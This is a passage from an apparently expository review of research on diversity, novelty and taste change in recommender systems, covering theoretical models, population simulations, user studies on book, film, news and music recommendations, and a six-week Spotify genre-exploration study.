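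*Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) reports mixed results for an algorithm with a setting much like λ. On some data, putting more weight on accuracy raised accuracy and lowered diversity, as expected. But on the Retailrocket and Tmall datasets, one change to the setting lowered both accuracy and diversity, and another raised both. A trade-off is unavoidable only once a system is doing as well as it can on both, and many systems probably haven't reached that point.

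### When a person will use only one item

Total relevance counts all three films as though the viewer will watch every one tonight, but she will probably watch only one. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that this mismatch explains part of the apparent conflict between breadth and relevance.

Suppose that she wants a thriller on 70 per cent of evenings and a documentary on 30 per cent, and the system can't predict which. Each film of the kind she wants has a 0.8 chance of suiting her, independently of the others, and a film of the other kind never suits her. A list of three thrillers contains at least one suitable film with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.69. The probability for two thrillers and a documentary is 0.7 × (1 − 0.2²) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.91.

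| List | Expected number of suitable films | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Three thrillers | 1.68 | 69% |
| Two thrillers, one documentary | 1.36 | 91% |
| One thriller, two documentaries | 1.04 | 85% |

A standard accuracy measure corresponds to the middle column, so it favours three thrillers. For someone who wants one film for the evening, the last column matters, and the mixed list scores far better there. It does so without any added reward for diversity, because each extra thriller helps much less than the one before. The first thriller raises the chance of success by 56 percentage points, the second by 11 and the third by about 2. The first documentary adds 24 points, so it should go on the list before the second thriller.

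If the system keeps adding whichever film helps most, a list of six will contain three thrillers and three documentaries, even though the viewer wants thrillers more than twice as often as documentaries. Peng and colleagues prove more generally that when every item of the wanted kind has the same chance of suiting the person, the best long list gives each kind equal space, however lopsided their tastes are.

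The result changes if films can be good to different degrees instead of simply suitable or not. Another thriller is then worth adding if it might be much better than those already on the list. For a viewer with 70/30 tastes, the formulas of Peng and colleagues give these shares in a long list:

| Assumption about films of the wanted kind | Thrillers | Documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| Each either suits her or doesn't, with equal chances | 50% | 50% |
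| Quality spread evenly between zero and a maximum | 60% | 40% |
| Quality follows an exponential distribution, so very good films are rare | 70% | 30% |
| Quality has a heavy tail (a Pareto distribution with α = 2), so a few films are far better than the rest | 84% | 16% |
| She watches every film on the list | 100% | 0% |

In the middle case, where quality follows an exponential distribution, the expected quality of the best of *a* films grows roughly as log *a*. One more thriller therefore adds about 0.7 ÷ (number of thrillers), and one more documentary adds about 0.3 ÷ (number of documentaries). These amounts are equal in the best list, so 70 per cent of its films are thrillers. The Netflix researcher Harald Steck had already proposed this proportion, under the name calibration, as a separate standard for recommenders. He worried that a system maximising accuracy would show only romances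 to someone who watches romances 70 per cent of the time and action films the rest. In Peng and colleagues' model, the same proportion follows from trying to find the viewer one good film.

Less intuitively, the model also implies that a kind of item should get more space if its items are less likely to suit the people who want that kind. Peng and colleagues compare this to supermarkets, which give more space to ice cream than to milk. More shoppers want milk, but almost any milk will satisfy them, whereas people are particular about ice cream. By the same formula, if thrillers suited our viewer with probability 0.8 and documentaries with probability 0.4, a long list should contain about three documentaries for every thriller.

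All this depends on her being able to find the right film in the list. If she played one of the three at random, the list of thrillers would succeed 56 per cent of the time and the mixed list only 45 per cent. If she could recognise the genre she wanted but not which film would suit her, the list of thrillers would still succeed 56 per cent of the time, but the mixed list would succeed 80 per cent of the time. So variety can help even if she can't judge which film would suit her, as long as she looks through the list and ignores what she isn't in the mood for. An app that automatically plays the top recommendation gives her no chance to do this.

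The argument is also weaker for playlists, where people may hear every song. It still holds when a person uses several items from a much longer list, but if they use every item, it implies that the list should be completely uniform. Peng and colleagues warn against following that conclusion, because the model leaves out any liking for variety itself. The listeners who complained to Lee about repetitive playlists seem to have had such a liking.

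In this model, variety helps only because the system is uncertain what the viewer wants tonight. If the system could identify tonight as a documentary evening, three documentaries would succeed 99 per cent of the time and there would be no reason to include a thriller. Better prediction would therefore reduce variety. The model also accounts only for tastes the viewer already has, so it never justifies showing her a musical that she has no chance of liking tonight but might learn to enjoy.

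### Tastes that depend on exposure

The case for showing her the musical requires a model in which tastes change. Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto's business school published one in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (2026) that economists had long treated taste as something people build through experience. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 model assumed that more experience of a good always makes it more enjoyable. In Knight's model, familiarity raises enjoyment at first and then lowers it. A listener gets little from an unfamiliar style, comes to appreciate it after hearing it several times, and tires of it if she hears it too often. A break restores some of her enjoyment.

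Suppose a platform can play a listener one of two styles for the next six months. She knows one well and is starting to tire of it.

| Enjoyment in month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Unfamiliar style | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 38 |

The unfamiliar style is better over six months, but its running total doesn't overtake the familiar style's until the fourth month. A platform that tested both for two months would find 12 points for the familiar style and 8 for the unfamiliar one. It would then drop the unfamiliar style, based on a prediction that was right for those two months.

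Knight gives two reasons why a system would make this mistake. One is a short planning horizon. Even a system that accurately models how familiarity works will explore too little if it plans only weeks or months ahead while tastes take years to develop. Platforms' experiments typically run for weeks or months, so they would miss most of the benefit of an acquired taste.

The other reason is that the system misinterprets engagement data. Engagement depends on a song's quality and on whether the listener has heard enough similar songs to appreciate it, so low engagement may mean that the song is bad or that the style is new to her. A system that treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality can't distinguish these cases, and it doesn't account for how its own recommendations made some styles familiar and left others unfamiliar. It stops recommending the unfamiliar styles, so it never collects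 the data that would correct the error. Knight calls the result a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the system's predictions are accurate as long as it keeps making the same recommendations, although listeners would be better off with different ones.

Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that in the model, the rate at which the misreading system tries new content eventually falls to zero. The system can also get stuck alternating between two poor choices. It plays a good item until the listener is sick of it, then plays a worse item just often enough to confirm it is worse, and never learns that a break would restore her enjoyment of the good one.

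Some randomness helps with both problems. When Knight added moderate prediction errors to the simulated system, it occasionally played unfamiliar content, which gave listeners a chance to develop a taste for it and a break from their favourites. The benefit was clearer with three or more items to choose from, because a precise system would never play a promising new item often enough for anyone to appreciate it. Too much randomness made listeners worse off, because the system then discarded useful information about their tastes.

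In this model, randomness compensates for a badly designed system. A platform that tracked familiarity and planned over years could introduce new styles and pause old ones on purpose, and Knight recommends both changes along with a deliberate commitment to more exploration. The argument is therefore about variety over time, which a diversity score for a single list may not capture. For example, a playlist that always mixes the same five genres could have high entropy every week and never introduce the listener to a new genre.

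Knight checked his mathematical results with 1,000 simulated trials but did not test them on listeners. In his model, the platform controls what people hear, but real listeners also find music through friends, films and parties, and they can skip a song they dislike before it becomes familiar. Knight's example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s. He argues that a modern algorithm would have suppressed it because early listeners were used to disco and funk. That may be right, but radio stations at the time also played little hip-hop, and it spread through other routes. Whether an algorithm could block those routes depends on how much of people's listening it controls.

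Other assumptions about psychology lead to different results. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) reports simulations of mere exposure, in which people drift towards whatever they see, whether or not they rate it highly. In these simulations, a system that explored more shifted people's tastes faster but left them with weaker preferences than a system that favoured engagement. If tastes work this way, varied recommendations may leave a person with many mild interests but no strong ones. Knight's listeners, by contrast, can become keen on something new, because they enjoy a style more as they get to know it, until they hear too much of it.

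A person could also have fixed tastes and be wrong about them. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), consumers learn their own preferences from what they have consumed. When they always consume two things together, they struggle to tell how much they like each one. For example, someone who always hears a new jazz artist between two songs by an old favourite may credit the favourite with some of the pleasure the new artist gave. Under some conditions in the model, a pleasant surprise from something a person underrated makes her think even more highly of things she already overrated. On this account, adding unfamiliar items to a familiar list is not always enough for people to discover what they like, because they also need to notice which item they enjoyed.

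### Simulations of the feedback loop

Knight's model is mainly about what one listener misses. Other researchers have simulated the feedback loop for whole populations.

Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar showed in *Blockbuster culture's next rise or fall* (2009) that recommendations can lead each person to explore more while concentrating demand on fewer products overall, a pattern that later researchers call the diversity paradox. The result depends mainly on the assumptions that consumers accept some recommendations and that the system bases them on past sales. Each consumer then buys things she would not have found alone, but the system sends many consumers to the same products because it has little data on products with few sales.

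*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) finds the same pattern with a different assumption about people. Its simulated users are uncertain how much they will like an item, and some are risk-averse, so without recommendations they tend to choose items similar to those they already know. Recommendations give them information about the rest of the catalogue, which makes each user more willing to explore but also coordinates their choices, so users become more alike. More diverse consumption does not always mean that users are better off.

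Some simulations do not find that individuals explore more. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) criticise earlier researchers for treating the filter bubble and homogenisation as opposite ends of one scale, where less of one must mean more of the other. They separately measured how much consumption differs between people and how varied each person's consumption is.

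In Anwar and colleagues' simulations, algorithms based on past behaviour mainly affected differences between people's consumption and did not significantly change the variety within one person's consumption. Homogenisation here means that simulated people with different underlying preferences consume similar things. The result is hard to check on a real platform because researchers can observe what people consume but have to guess what they would prefer without the recommendations.

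*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these simulations, extending the team's earlier work on shoppers. The researchers started from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, and simulated two further years of purchases and listening. Each simulated choice had a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, of coming from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise, the person chose from a pool in which 40 per cent of the items were popular with everyone, 40 per cent were things they had often chosen before and 20 per cent were random items new to them. The system retrained on everyone's choices each month. The researchers repeated this with eight algorithms and with adoption rates from 0, where people ignore the recommendations, to 1, where they choose only from them.

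At the end of the two years, the diversity paradox appeared most clearly on Amazon. When people relied fully on recommendations, each person's purchases were slightly more diverse under most algorithms, but purchases across the population were more concentrated. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the Gini index for all purchases rose from 0.71 when people ignored recommendations to 0.95 when they relied on them completely. Three algorithms more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases. On Last.fm, greater reliance on recommendations made individual listening much more diverse, while concentration across the population changed little.

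The algorithm mattered too. SpectralCF sent Amazon customers almost exclusively to the most popular items, while ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to a person's past choices, also increased purchases of less popular ones. Field evidence also suggests that concentration isn't inevitable. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a Netflix experiment with 8.5 million users in which better recommendations shifted viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones.

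Barlacchi and colleagues then followed the same simulations month by month and found that individual diversity fell steadily at every adoption rate. People who relied more on recommendations started with more diverse consumption, but it narrowed in much the same way as everyone else's. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory, and that studies that measure diversity only once will miss the decline.

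The results don't fully support that conclusion. Individual diversity also fell when the adoption rate was 0, so recommendations can't be the only cause. After two years, simulated Last.fm users who followed recommendations still had more diverse listening than those who ignored them, although it was less diverse than when they started.

The way the simulated people choose for themselves may explain some of the decline. They choose from a pool made up mostly of items that are already popular or that they have often chosen before, and each choice makes an item more likely to be in the pool next time. The measure may also contribute, because Barlacchi and colleagues treat a higher Gini index for a person's history as lower diversity, but the index can rise as a history gets longer even if the person's habits stay the same. Suppose a listener always gives half her plays to a favourite artist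 and spreads the rest over others. After two plays, she has heard two artists once each, and the index is 0. After eight, she may have heard her favourite four times and four others once each, and the index is 0.3.

The same measure can overstate exploration. Someone who splits her time evenly between two artists she has known for years scores as more diverse than someone who mostly plays one favourite but has just tried two new artists. Barlacchi and colleagues found something like this with SpectralCF on Last.fm, where listeners spread their plays more evenly over music they already knew rather than discovering more new music.

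Their simulated people also never get bored. They follow recommendations at a fixed rate, no matter how good or repetitive these are, and choosing an item many times doesn't make it less attractive to them. In Knight's model, people who hear too much of one style stop enjoying it. If the simulated Last.fm listeners behaved like that, some would presumably look for something else, and their listening might not narrow as steadily.

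## Controlled user studies: variety and satisfaction

Simulations can show how recommendations change what people consume, but they rely on assumptions about what people enjoy. In a user study, researchers give real people broader or narrower recommendations and ask what they think of them. Most of these studies take place in a single sitting, and participants often judge books or films they have not yet read or watched.

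### Adding topics to a book list

Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005) wrote *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* partly in response to their own experience as customers. One of them was recommended only books by the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and another complained that all his recommendations were for books by Tolkien. Each suggestion was reasonable, but the lists covered none of the two men's other reading interests.

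Their remedy picks ten books from the 50 that an ordinary recommender ranks highest. Like maximal marginal relevance, it builds the list one item at a time, but it combines ranks instead of scores. One rank orders the remaining books by relevance, and the other by how much they differ from the books already picked:

combined rank = (1 − Θ) × relevance rank + Θ × dissimilarity rank

The book with the lowest combined rank is the next pick. A higher Θ (theta) means more variety, unlike a higher λ. Suppose one book is 4th for relevance and 20th for dissimilarity, and another is 15th for relevance and 1st for dissimilarity. The first book wins at Θ = 0.3, with a score of 8.8 against 10.8, but the second wins at Θ = 0.4, with 9.4 against 10.4. The researchers measured how dissimilar two books were using Amazon's subject classification, which had 13,525 topics.

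Ziegler and colleagues then recruited members of BookCrossing, a website where people exchange books, and 2,125 completed the survey. Each person saw one list of ten books. Half the lists came from item-based filtering, which uses other people's ratings to find books similar to those the reader has liked. The other half came from user-based filtering, which recommends books liked by readers with similar ratings. They tested each algorithm at six values of Θ, so about 177 people saw each of the 12 kinds of list. Participants rated the individual books, said how much of their range of reading interests the list covered, and rated the list as a whole.

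| As Θ rose from 0 to 0.9 | Item-based lists | User-based lists |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of individual books | Fell overall | Fell |
| Perceived range (out of 5) | Jumped to 3.19 by Θ = 0.3, then barely changed | Rose gradually, reaching a similar level at Θ = 0.9 |
| Rating of the whole list | Highest at Θ = 0.4, and lower at 0.9 than at 0 | No significant change |

The item-based results are the usual evidence that people like a moderate amount of variety even when it makes the average recommendation less accurate, but this evidence is weaker than its reputation. The peak at Θ = 0.4 was significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent, and the average ratings for all 12 kinds of list fell between 3 and 3.6 out of 5. However, the peak also came from a small change to the lists. On average, no more than three of the ten books differed from the original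 list.

The fall in ratings of individual books is also hard to interpret. Participants rated each book from 1 to 4 by how much it interested them, but the researchers scored it 5 if the participant had already read it. If diversification replaced books that people had read with equally interesting ones they hadn't, the average rating would fall.

Diversification made a clear difference only to the item-based algorithm. Without it, people liked item-based lists slightly less than user-based ones, but with Θ at 0.3 or 0.4 they liked them more. Ziegler and colleagues had suspected that item-based systems were especially prone to repetition. If they were right, added variety mainly helps when a list is already too repetitive, which fits the theoretical argument that each further item of the same kind is worth less than the last.

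### Whether people notice the variety

In the item-based lists, readers' ratings of range stopped rising after Θ = 0.3, although the computed similarity between the books kept falling. Ziegler and colleagues thought people might be able to notice variety only up to a point. They also suggested that readers who found little of interest in the most diverse lists might have rated them lower on every question, including the one about range.

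That second possibility complicates any claim that perceived variety makes people satisfied. In the researchers' statistical model, perceived range and the ratings of individual books were both clearly associated with satisfaction, and together they accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in how people rated whole lists. But the researchers had randomly assigned only the algorithm and the value of Θ. Each reader's sense of variety came from the same survey as the satisfaction rating, and people who like a list may describe it as varied because they like it. The comparison between values of Θ avoids this problem, but it showed much weaker effects than the association in the model.

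In *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024) studied how computed diversity relates to perceived diversity. Participants saw several lists of eight films or books side by side and dragged each list into position according to how diverse it seemed. The researchers had generated the lists with different diversity measures, at several settings between pure relevance and pure diversity. Some measures used genres or plot descriptions, and others used patterns in users' ratings.

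People usually recognised which list was more diverse when the settings were far apart, but they quickly got worse at this as the settings got closer. They saw more diversity in lists varied by genre or plot than in lists varied by rating patterns, even though the procedure gave each measure the same weight. This is probably because a viewer can see that one film is a western and another a musical, but can't see that two thrillers attract different audiences. Even when one list was clearly more diverse by all the measures, many participants disagreed. A platform could therefore raise its diversity score substantially without users noticing.

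### Why novelty can lower satisfaction

For *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms* (2014), Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues asked users of the film site MovieLens to compare lists from three common algorithms. Participants judged how novel, diverse, accurate and personalised the lists were, then chose which recommender they would like to use in future. They were more satisfied with lists they found more diverse and less satisfied with lists they found more novel, and their satisfaction predicted which recommender they chose.

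The two findings are compatible because a list can be varied without being unfamiliar. *Alien*, *Amélie* and *Toy Story* make a varied list, and many film fans have seen all three. Ten unfamiliar titles, even excellent ones, lack the reassurance that Swearingen and Sinha's users got from familiar suggestions. That reassurance matters especially when people are choosing which recommender to use.

Unfamiliar items also take more work to judge. A person knows immediately what they think of a film they have seen, but has to read a description of one they haven't and guess whether they would enjoy it. Some of the apparent dislike of novelty may be impatience with this work.

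In 2019, Li Chen and colleagues published a survey of more than 3,000 customers of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. Customers who found a recommendation serendipitous were more satisfied with it and more willing to buy it, and serendipity had a larger effect than novelty. According to Oku's (2026) summary in *RecField*, novelty and unexpectedness contributed to satisfaction by making a recommendation feel serendipitous. Among more curious customers, novelty was more strongly linked to serendipity, and serendipity to satisfaction.

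Suppose a shop shows someone ten products she has never seen, and she would love four and dislike six. All ten are novel, but only the four she would love can be serendipitous. Unlike a survey question about serendipity, one about novelty covers bad surprises as well as good ones. Novelty could lower satisfaction in one study and raise it in another simply because the shares of good and bad surprises differ.

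The link between serendipity and satisfaction is partly a matter of definition, because someone who agrees that a recommendation was a pleasant surprise has already said that it pleased them. The Taobao survey is good evidence that pleasant surprises matter to shoppers, but weaker evidence that a platform should recommend more surprising things, because the platform must choose before it knows which surprises will please. The survey also measured customers' perceptions all at once and did not randomly assign some customers to see more unexpected products, so other differences between customers could explain some of the association.

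### Choosing from many good options

People often find it harder to choose from a large set of attractive options than from a small one, and may end up no happier with their choice. Psychologists call this choice overload. It matters for breadth objectives because a longer or more attractive list may look like an improvement but be harder to choose from.

In 2010, Bollen, Knijnenburg and colleagues had people choose a film from a list of 5 recommendations, a list of 20 highly ranked ones, or a list of 20 that included weaker ones. Participants found the long list of good films more attractive than the short list, but also harder to choose from. These two effects roughly cancelled out, so people were no more satisfied with the film they picked. They also spent longer looking through the long list of good films.

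Choosing from a list may be difficult because the items are similar, as well as because the list is long. A viewer can choose between a thriller and a documentary by deciding what she is in the mood for, but to choose among five well-reviewed thrillers she has to look for smaller differences, and each film she rejects is nearly as good as the one she picks. In 2016, Willemsen and colleagues therefore tried making lists more diverse without making them longer. They chose films that differed in the hidden features a recommender learns from ratings, such as appeal to a particular audience. People found small, diverse sets easier to choose from than standard lists of the top predictions, and about as satisfying.

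Varying a list by rating patterns may be useful even though people have trouble seeing the variety. Dokoupil and colleagues found that lists varied this way seemed less diverse than lists varied by genre. But in Willemsen and colleagues' study, spreading films out along features learned from ratings made choosing easier. Asking users only whether they liked a list, or whether it seemed varied, could miss this benefit.

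The two choice studies also distinguish how varied the options are from how many there are. Five films from five genres give a viewer more variety than twenty similar thrillers, with far fewer films to compare. A breadth objective could make choosing harder if it only adds options, but easier if it replaces near-duplicates with different ones.

### Placement, nudges and introductions

People may overlook the unfamiliar items in a list. In studies published in 2011 and 2012, Ge and colleagues put comedies into lists of recommended action films. Even comedies that didn't suit the person's tastes could go almost unnoticed, depending on where in the list they appeared. A few poorly chosen items added for variety may therefore do little harm to a user's opinion of a list. But if users barely notice the added items, their rating of the whole list is weak evidence of whether they would welcome those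 items.

Early in 2022, researchers tested a way for a platform to draw attention to books outside a user's favourite genres. The 1,064 participants were users of Livros & Citações, a Brazilian book recommendation site. They chose their favourite genres from six, browsed 24 books in an app, and then saved books to a reading list. Every second book was off-profile, meaning it came from a genre the person had not chosen. About half the participants saw a label beside each off-profile book, such as "Recommended by Stephen King" or a note that 90 per cent of readers liked it. These labels are nudges, small changes in presentation that steer people's choices without removing any options.

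| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Off-profile share of saved books | About 30% | About 36% |
| Book descriptions opened per person | 1.21 | 1.58 |
| Average time spent choosing | 252 seconds | 331 seconds |
| Gini index of saved books over genres | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The labels led people to save more books from outside their usual genres. Across the whole group, saved books were also spread more evenly over genres, with more non-fiction and less romance. Even without labels, almost a third of saved books were from outside the reader's usual genres, so these readers were already fairly open to other genres. They may not be typical readers, since over 90 per cent were women and more than half were between 18 and 25.

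Of the 762 participants who answered a questionnaire afterwards, those who had seen the labels were also slightly less satisfied with the books they had saved and with the app. They found it less clear why the app had recommended the books, and they were less inclined to use the app again or to read what they had saved. Each difference was less than 5 per cent, and average answers on satisfaction and future intentions stayed above 4 out of 5. Both groups received recommendations by the same rules, so the differences probably came from the labels rather than from worse books.

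A more varied reading list is a poor result if its owner is less likely to read it. The researchers recorded which books people saved and what they said they intended to do, but not whether they opened the books. Some readers might have saved a book because a label said Stephen King liked it, then realised a few minutes later that they still don't enjoy horror. One type of label also showed how many people had favourited the book that day, but the researchers had made these numbers up. A platform that used invented numbers to broaden people's choices would be misleading them, whatever they ended up reading.

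People did not report seeing more diversity when the recommendations had labels. About 100 people in each group wrote comments, and only 5 or 6 per cent of them mentioned books from genres they had not selected, although these made up half the list. None mentioned the labels. People don't write down everything they notice, but the scarcity of such comments fits Ge and colleagues' finding that people may not remark on items outside their profile.

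A gentler way to broaden people's tastes is to explain why something unfamiliar might be worth trying. *Let Me Introduce You* (2026) describes a user study in which songs outside listeners' usual tastes came with introductions. Some introductions drew the listener into a story, and others gave information about the artist or the music's social setting. The study measured taste-broadening serendipity, the feeling of discovering something of value beyond one's usual preferences. Being absorbed in a story predicted this feeling most strongly. Learning something new had a weaker effect but was easier to produce. A platform might therefore do better with a few interesting facts than with a story, which has a stronger effect when it absorbs listeners but often doesn't absorb them.

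Recommendations can also influence people who don't follow them. Oku built a web application, RecField, in which people arrange films on a canvas and group related ones together. One version suggested more films for each group, under labels such as "Director: Hayao Miyazaki", and the other made no suggestions. Fifty-seven people in Japan each used one version to create a profile of their film tastes, marking any film that interested them as a favourite.

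People who were given suggestions rated their favourites higher than the other group did, both for making them want to watch the film (4.02 out of 5 against 3.61) and for broadening their preferences (3.16 against 2.61). Both effects were small, about 0.2 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The films were no more novel or unexpected than the other group's, and the two groups' ratings of the system as a whole did not differ significantly.

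Only 14 per cent of the rated favourites came directly from the suggestions. Films that people added by other routes had similar ratings, and Oku takes this as a sign that the suggestions prompted people to explore and to reconsider films they already knew. That is plausible, since a list of Miyazaki's films might remind someone of one they had meant to see. But the statistical tests treated 198 ratings from 55 people as independent. One enthusiastic person could contribute five high ratings, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

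### Giving people a way out of a repetitive feed

A system can let people ask for unfamiliar items instead of mixing them into a list. *Surprise me!*, by Lin, Trilling and colleagues, tested this with a news app in the Netherlands between November 2023 and January 2024. Each page showed nine articles, and a "surprise box" hid the middle one until the user clicked on it. The hidden article was always random. For 57 participants, the other eight resembled articles they had clicked on before, and for the other 61 they were random too. All 118 had used the app on at least five days, so the experiment was longer than most in this section.

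The box accounted for 14 per cent of clicks on average, and its share was 11 percentage points higher among people with personalised feeds than among those with random feeds. That works out to about 20 per cent of clicks in the personalised group and about 9 per cent in the random group. If people had clicked on all nine positions equally often, the box would have received 11 per cent. People with personalised feeds therefore used it almost twice as often as chance would predict, and people with random feeds used it slightly less often than chance.

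Participants' comments help explain this. Almost everyone with a personalised feed complained about a lack of diversity, and one person described "too many weather articles". The result shows that people will look for a way out of a monotonous feed, but this feed was deliberately simple and relied only on the similarity between articles, so people might not do the same with a better one.

In the random group, people rated articles from the box about 0.6 points lower for relevance, on a scale from 0 to 5, than other articles they had clicked on. Both came from the same random selection, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the presentation may have affected how people judged the content. A simpler explanation is that people could read the other headlines and skip articles that looked dull, but had to open a hidden article to find out whether it was dull.

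The lower ratings therefore result from choosing blindly, which some participants seemed willing to accept. Several enjoyed the suspense, and one woman said the box had shown her news she "would not normally read". The box also leaves the decision to the user, unlike the labels on the Brazilian site, which appeared whether or not the reader wanted help leaving familiar genres. This difference may affect satisfaction, but no experiment here compares the two designs.

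### When people feel they know enough

A person can be content with a narrow selection because they don't know what is missing. A 2025 experiment by Giwon Bahg, Vladimir Sloutsky and Brandon Turner shows how this can happen when people use recommendations to learn. The 346 participants studied imaginary, crystal-like aliens and tried to work out how to sort them into types. Nobody could have known anything about the aliens beforehand, so existing opinions could not explain the results.

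Each alien had six features that differed between types, such as a square that was nearly black in some and pale grey in others. Grey boxes covered the features until the participant clicked on them. In one condition, participants had to examine every feature. In another, they could choose which features to look at, and a personalisation algorithm selected the next aliens based on what they were likely to explore. According to SciTechDaily, this encouraged them over time to keep looking at the same features.

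People guided by the algorithm looked at fewer features and kept to the same ones. When they later had to classify new aliens, they were often wrong but still confident. Bahg reported that they were even more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Turner's explanation is that people assume what they have learned also applies to the parts they never looked at.

Because one group had to look at everything and the other could skip features, comparing them can't show how much of the gap came from personalisation and how much from the freedom to skip. Participants could at any time have uncovered the features they were missing. This makes the experiment a reasonable imitation of a streaming service or news app, where other material is available but people may have no reason to look for it.

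The researchers give the example of someone who wants to explore an unfamiliar country's films. She starts with an action thriller because it is first in the list, and the service then recommends more thrillers. She might enjoy every film and give the service five stars, but still come away with a mistaken idea of the country's cinema. A satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal this, because she doesn't know about the comedies and dramas she missed.

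A breadth objective could therefore be worthwhile for someone who wants to learn, even if it slightly lowers satisfaction. However, the experiment doesn't test such an objective, and showing people a wider selection of aliens wouldn't help much if they kept looking at the same two features.

### Ratings from a single session

Unlike click records, short studies let researchers ask people what they noticed and how hard it was to choose. Researchers can also hold almost everything constant, as in the Brazilian experiment, where small labels lowered satisfaction with the same kind of list. Click records would not have shown that the readers who saved more books outside their profiles were also less keen to read them.

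First impressions may not predict what people do later. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, a follow-up on the live MovieLens site, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015) gave people a control for switching between algorithms. A quarter of users tried it, and most of them switched only a few times before settling on one. The algorithms produced measurably different lists, but these differences did not directly predict which algorithm people chose.

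Judging items before using them can bias the results in either direction. A single session probably understates the value of novelty, because people have to assess an unfamiliar film immediately but can only enjoy it later, when they watch it. In Knight's model of acquired tastes, the pleasure might take months to develop. But a session may also overstate the value of variety. A BookCrossing member could appreciate a list for including a history of algebra without having to read the book, and people who save a book or say they want to watch a film have not yet spent any time on it.

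Repetition also changes the experience. A Heinlein fan might enjoy a list of ten Heinlein novels once, but would probably get annoyed by the same list every week, like the participants who complained about their news feeds after several days. Trust can also grow with use, so someone who has enjoyed twenty recommendations may try an unfamiliar film that they would have rated poorly when they first used the system. To measure these changes, researchers have to follow the same people over weeks and record what they return to.

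## Studies over several weeks: whether tastes change

Suppose a music service starts recommending jazz to someone who rarely listens to it. She may play a few tracks because they are in front of her (trial). She may come to enjoy them (liking). Months later, she may put on a jazz album without a recommendation or reminder (unprompted choice). A platform can produce trial just by changing what it recommends, but it can't make people like what they try. Unprompted choice is the best evidence that someone's tastes have changed. To observe it, researchers have to keep watching after the recommendations stop, or get records from outside the recommender.

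Few researchers have followed the same people for long enough to see whether their tastes change. Most of the longer studies are about music, where a person can hear dozens of unfamiliar songs in a few weeks.

### Six weeks with an unfamiliar genre

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, asked Spotify users to explore a new genre in four sessions over six weeks. They recruited only regular Spotify listeners, through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants logged in with their Spotify accounts, which let the researchers see the tracks they played most. Participants then chose one of 13 genres from a list that started with those furthest from their usual listening. Classical was the most common choice.

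The exploration tool gave each track in the chosen genre two scores, one for how well it matched the tracks the listener already played and one for how typical it was of the genre. Both scores used four features of the sound: energy, danceability, acousticness and valence, which is roughly how cheerful a track sounds. A weight w combined them:

score = w × match with the listener + (1 − w) × typicality of the genre

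In an invented example, a fan of lively pop explores classical music. A brisk waltz scores 0.9 for match and 0.3 for typicality, while a slow string quartet scores 0.2 for match and 0.9 for typicality. Match has weight w and typicality has weight 1 − w. With w = 0.8, the waltz ranks first, by 0.78 to 0.34. With w = 0.2, the quartet ranks first, by 0.76 to 0.42.

In the first session, Liang and Willemsen randomly set w to 0.2 or 0.8 for each participant, saved the resulting playlist to the participant's Spotify account and asked them to listen to it over the next week. From the second session on, participants could set w themselves with a slider and save a new playlist. Of the 338 people who completed the first two sessions, 251 completed all four.

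The starting value of w had a brief effect. In the second session, people who had started with the more typical playlist set the slider about 0.08 lower than those who had started with the more personalised one. The difference then faded, and the average setting ended up around 0.6 in both groups, although individuals moved the slider a good deal between sessions. Half the participants could see their earlier positions on a chart, but this did not keep them close to where they had started. Effects also faded in Spotify's experiment with podcast recommendations.

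People who had chosen a genre far from their usual listening were more satisfied with the more typical playlist than with the personalised one. Someone who picks classical music out of curiosity, for example, may want to hear what it is like, rather than the few classical pieces that sound most like pop.

| What participants reported | First playlist | Third playlist |
|---|---|---|
| Listened at least twice | 86% | 55% |
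| Used it to find other artists or songs | 32% | 27% |
| Deleted at least one song | 1.1% | 9.5% |

Participants found the later playlists slightly more helpful for exploring the genre and better suited to their tastes, but they were no more satisfied with them and listened to them less. This looks more like people learning to use a tool than coming to love a genre. Six weeks may be too short for tastes to change, as Knight's model suggests.

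Spotify's records provide some evidence that does not depend on what participants said. Liang and Willemsen averaged the four sound features over each person's most-played tracks, did the same for the chosen genre, and measured the straight-line distance between the two averages. Over the six weeks, this distance fell by 0.034 on average, a small but statistically clear shift. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, so the change is about as large as the average acousticness of someone's favourites rising from 0.30 to 0.334 with the other three features unchanged.

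Every participant used the tool, so we can't tell how much their listening would have changed without it. Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that something else may have caused the shift. For example, someone whose recent listening was unusually far from classical music might have drifted back towards it anyway. The playlists may also have produced the shift directly, because participants had agreed to play them on Spotify, and those plays could have put the playlists' songs among their most-played tracks. Daily Spotify users shifted less than occasional users, as one would expect if the playlists made up a smaller part of their listening.

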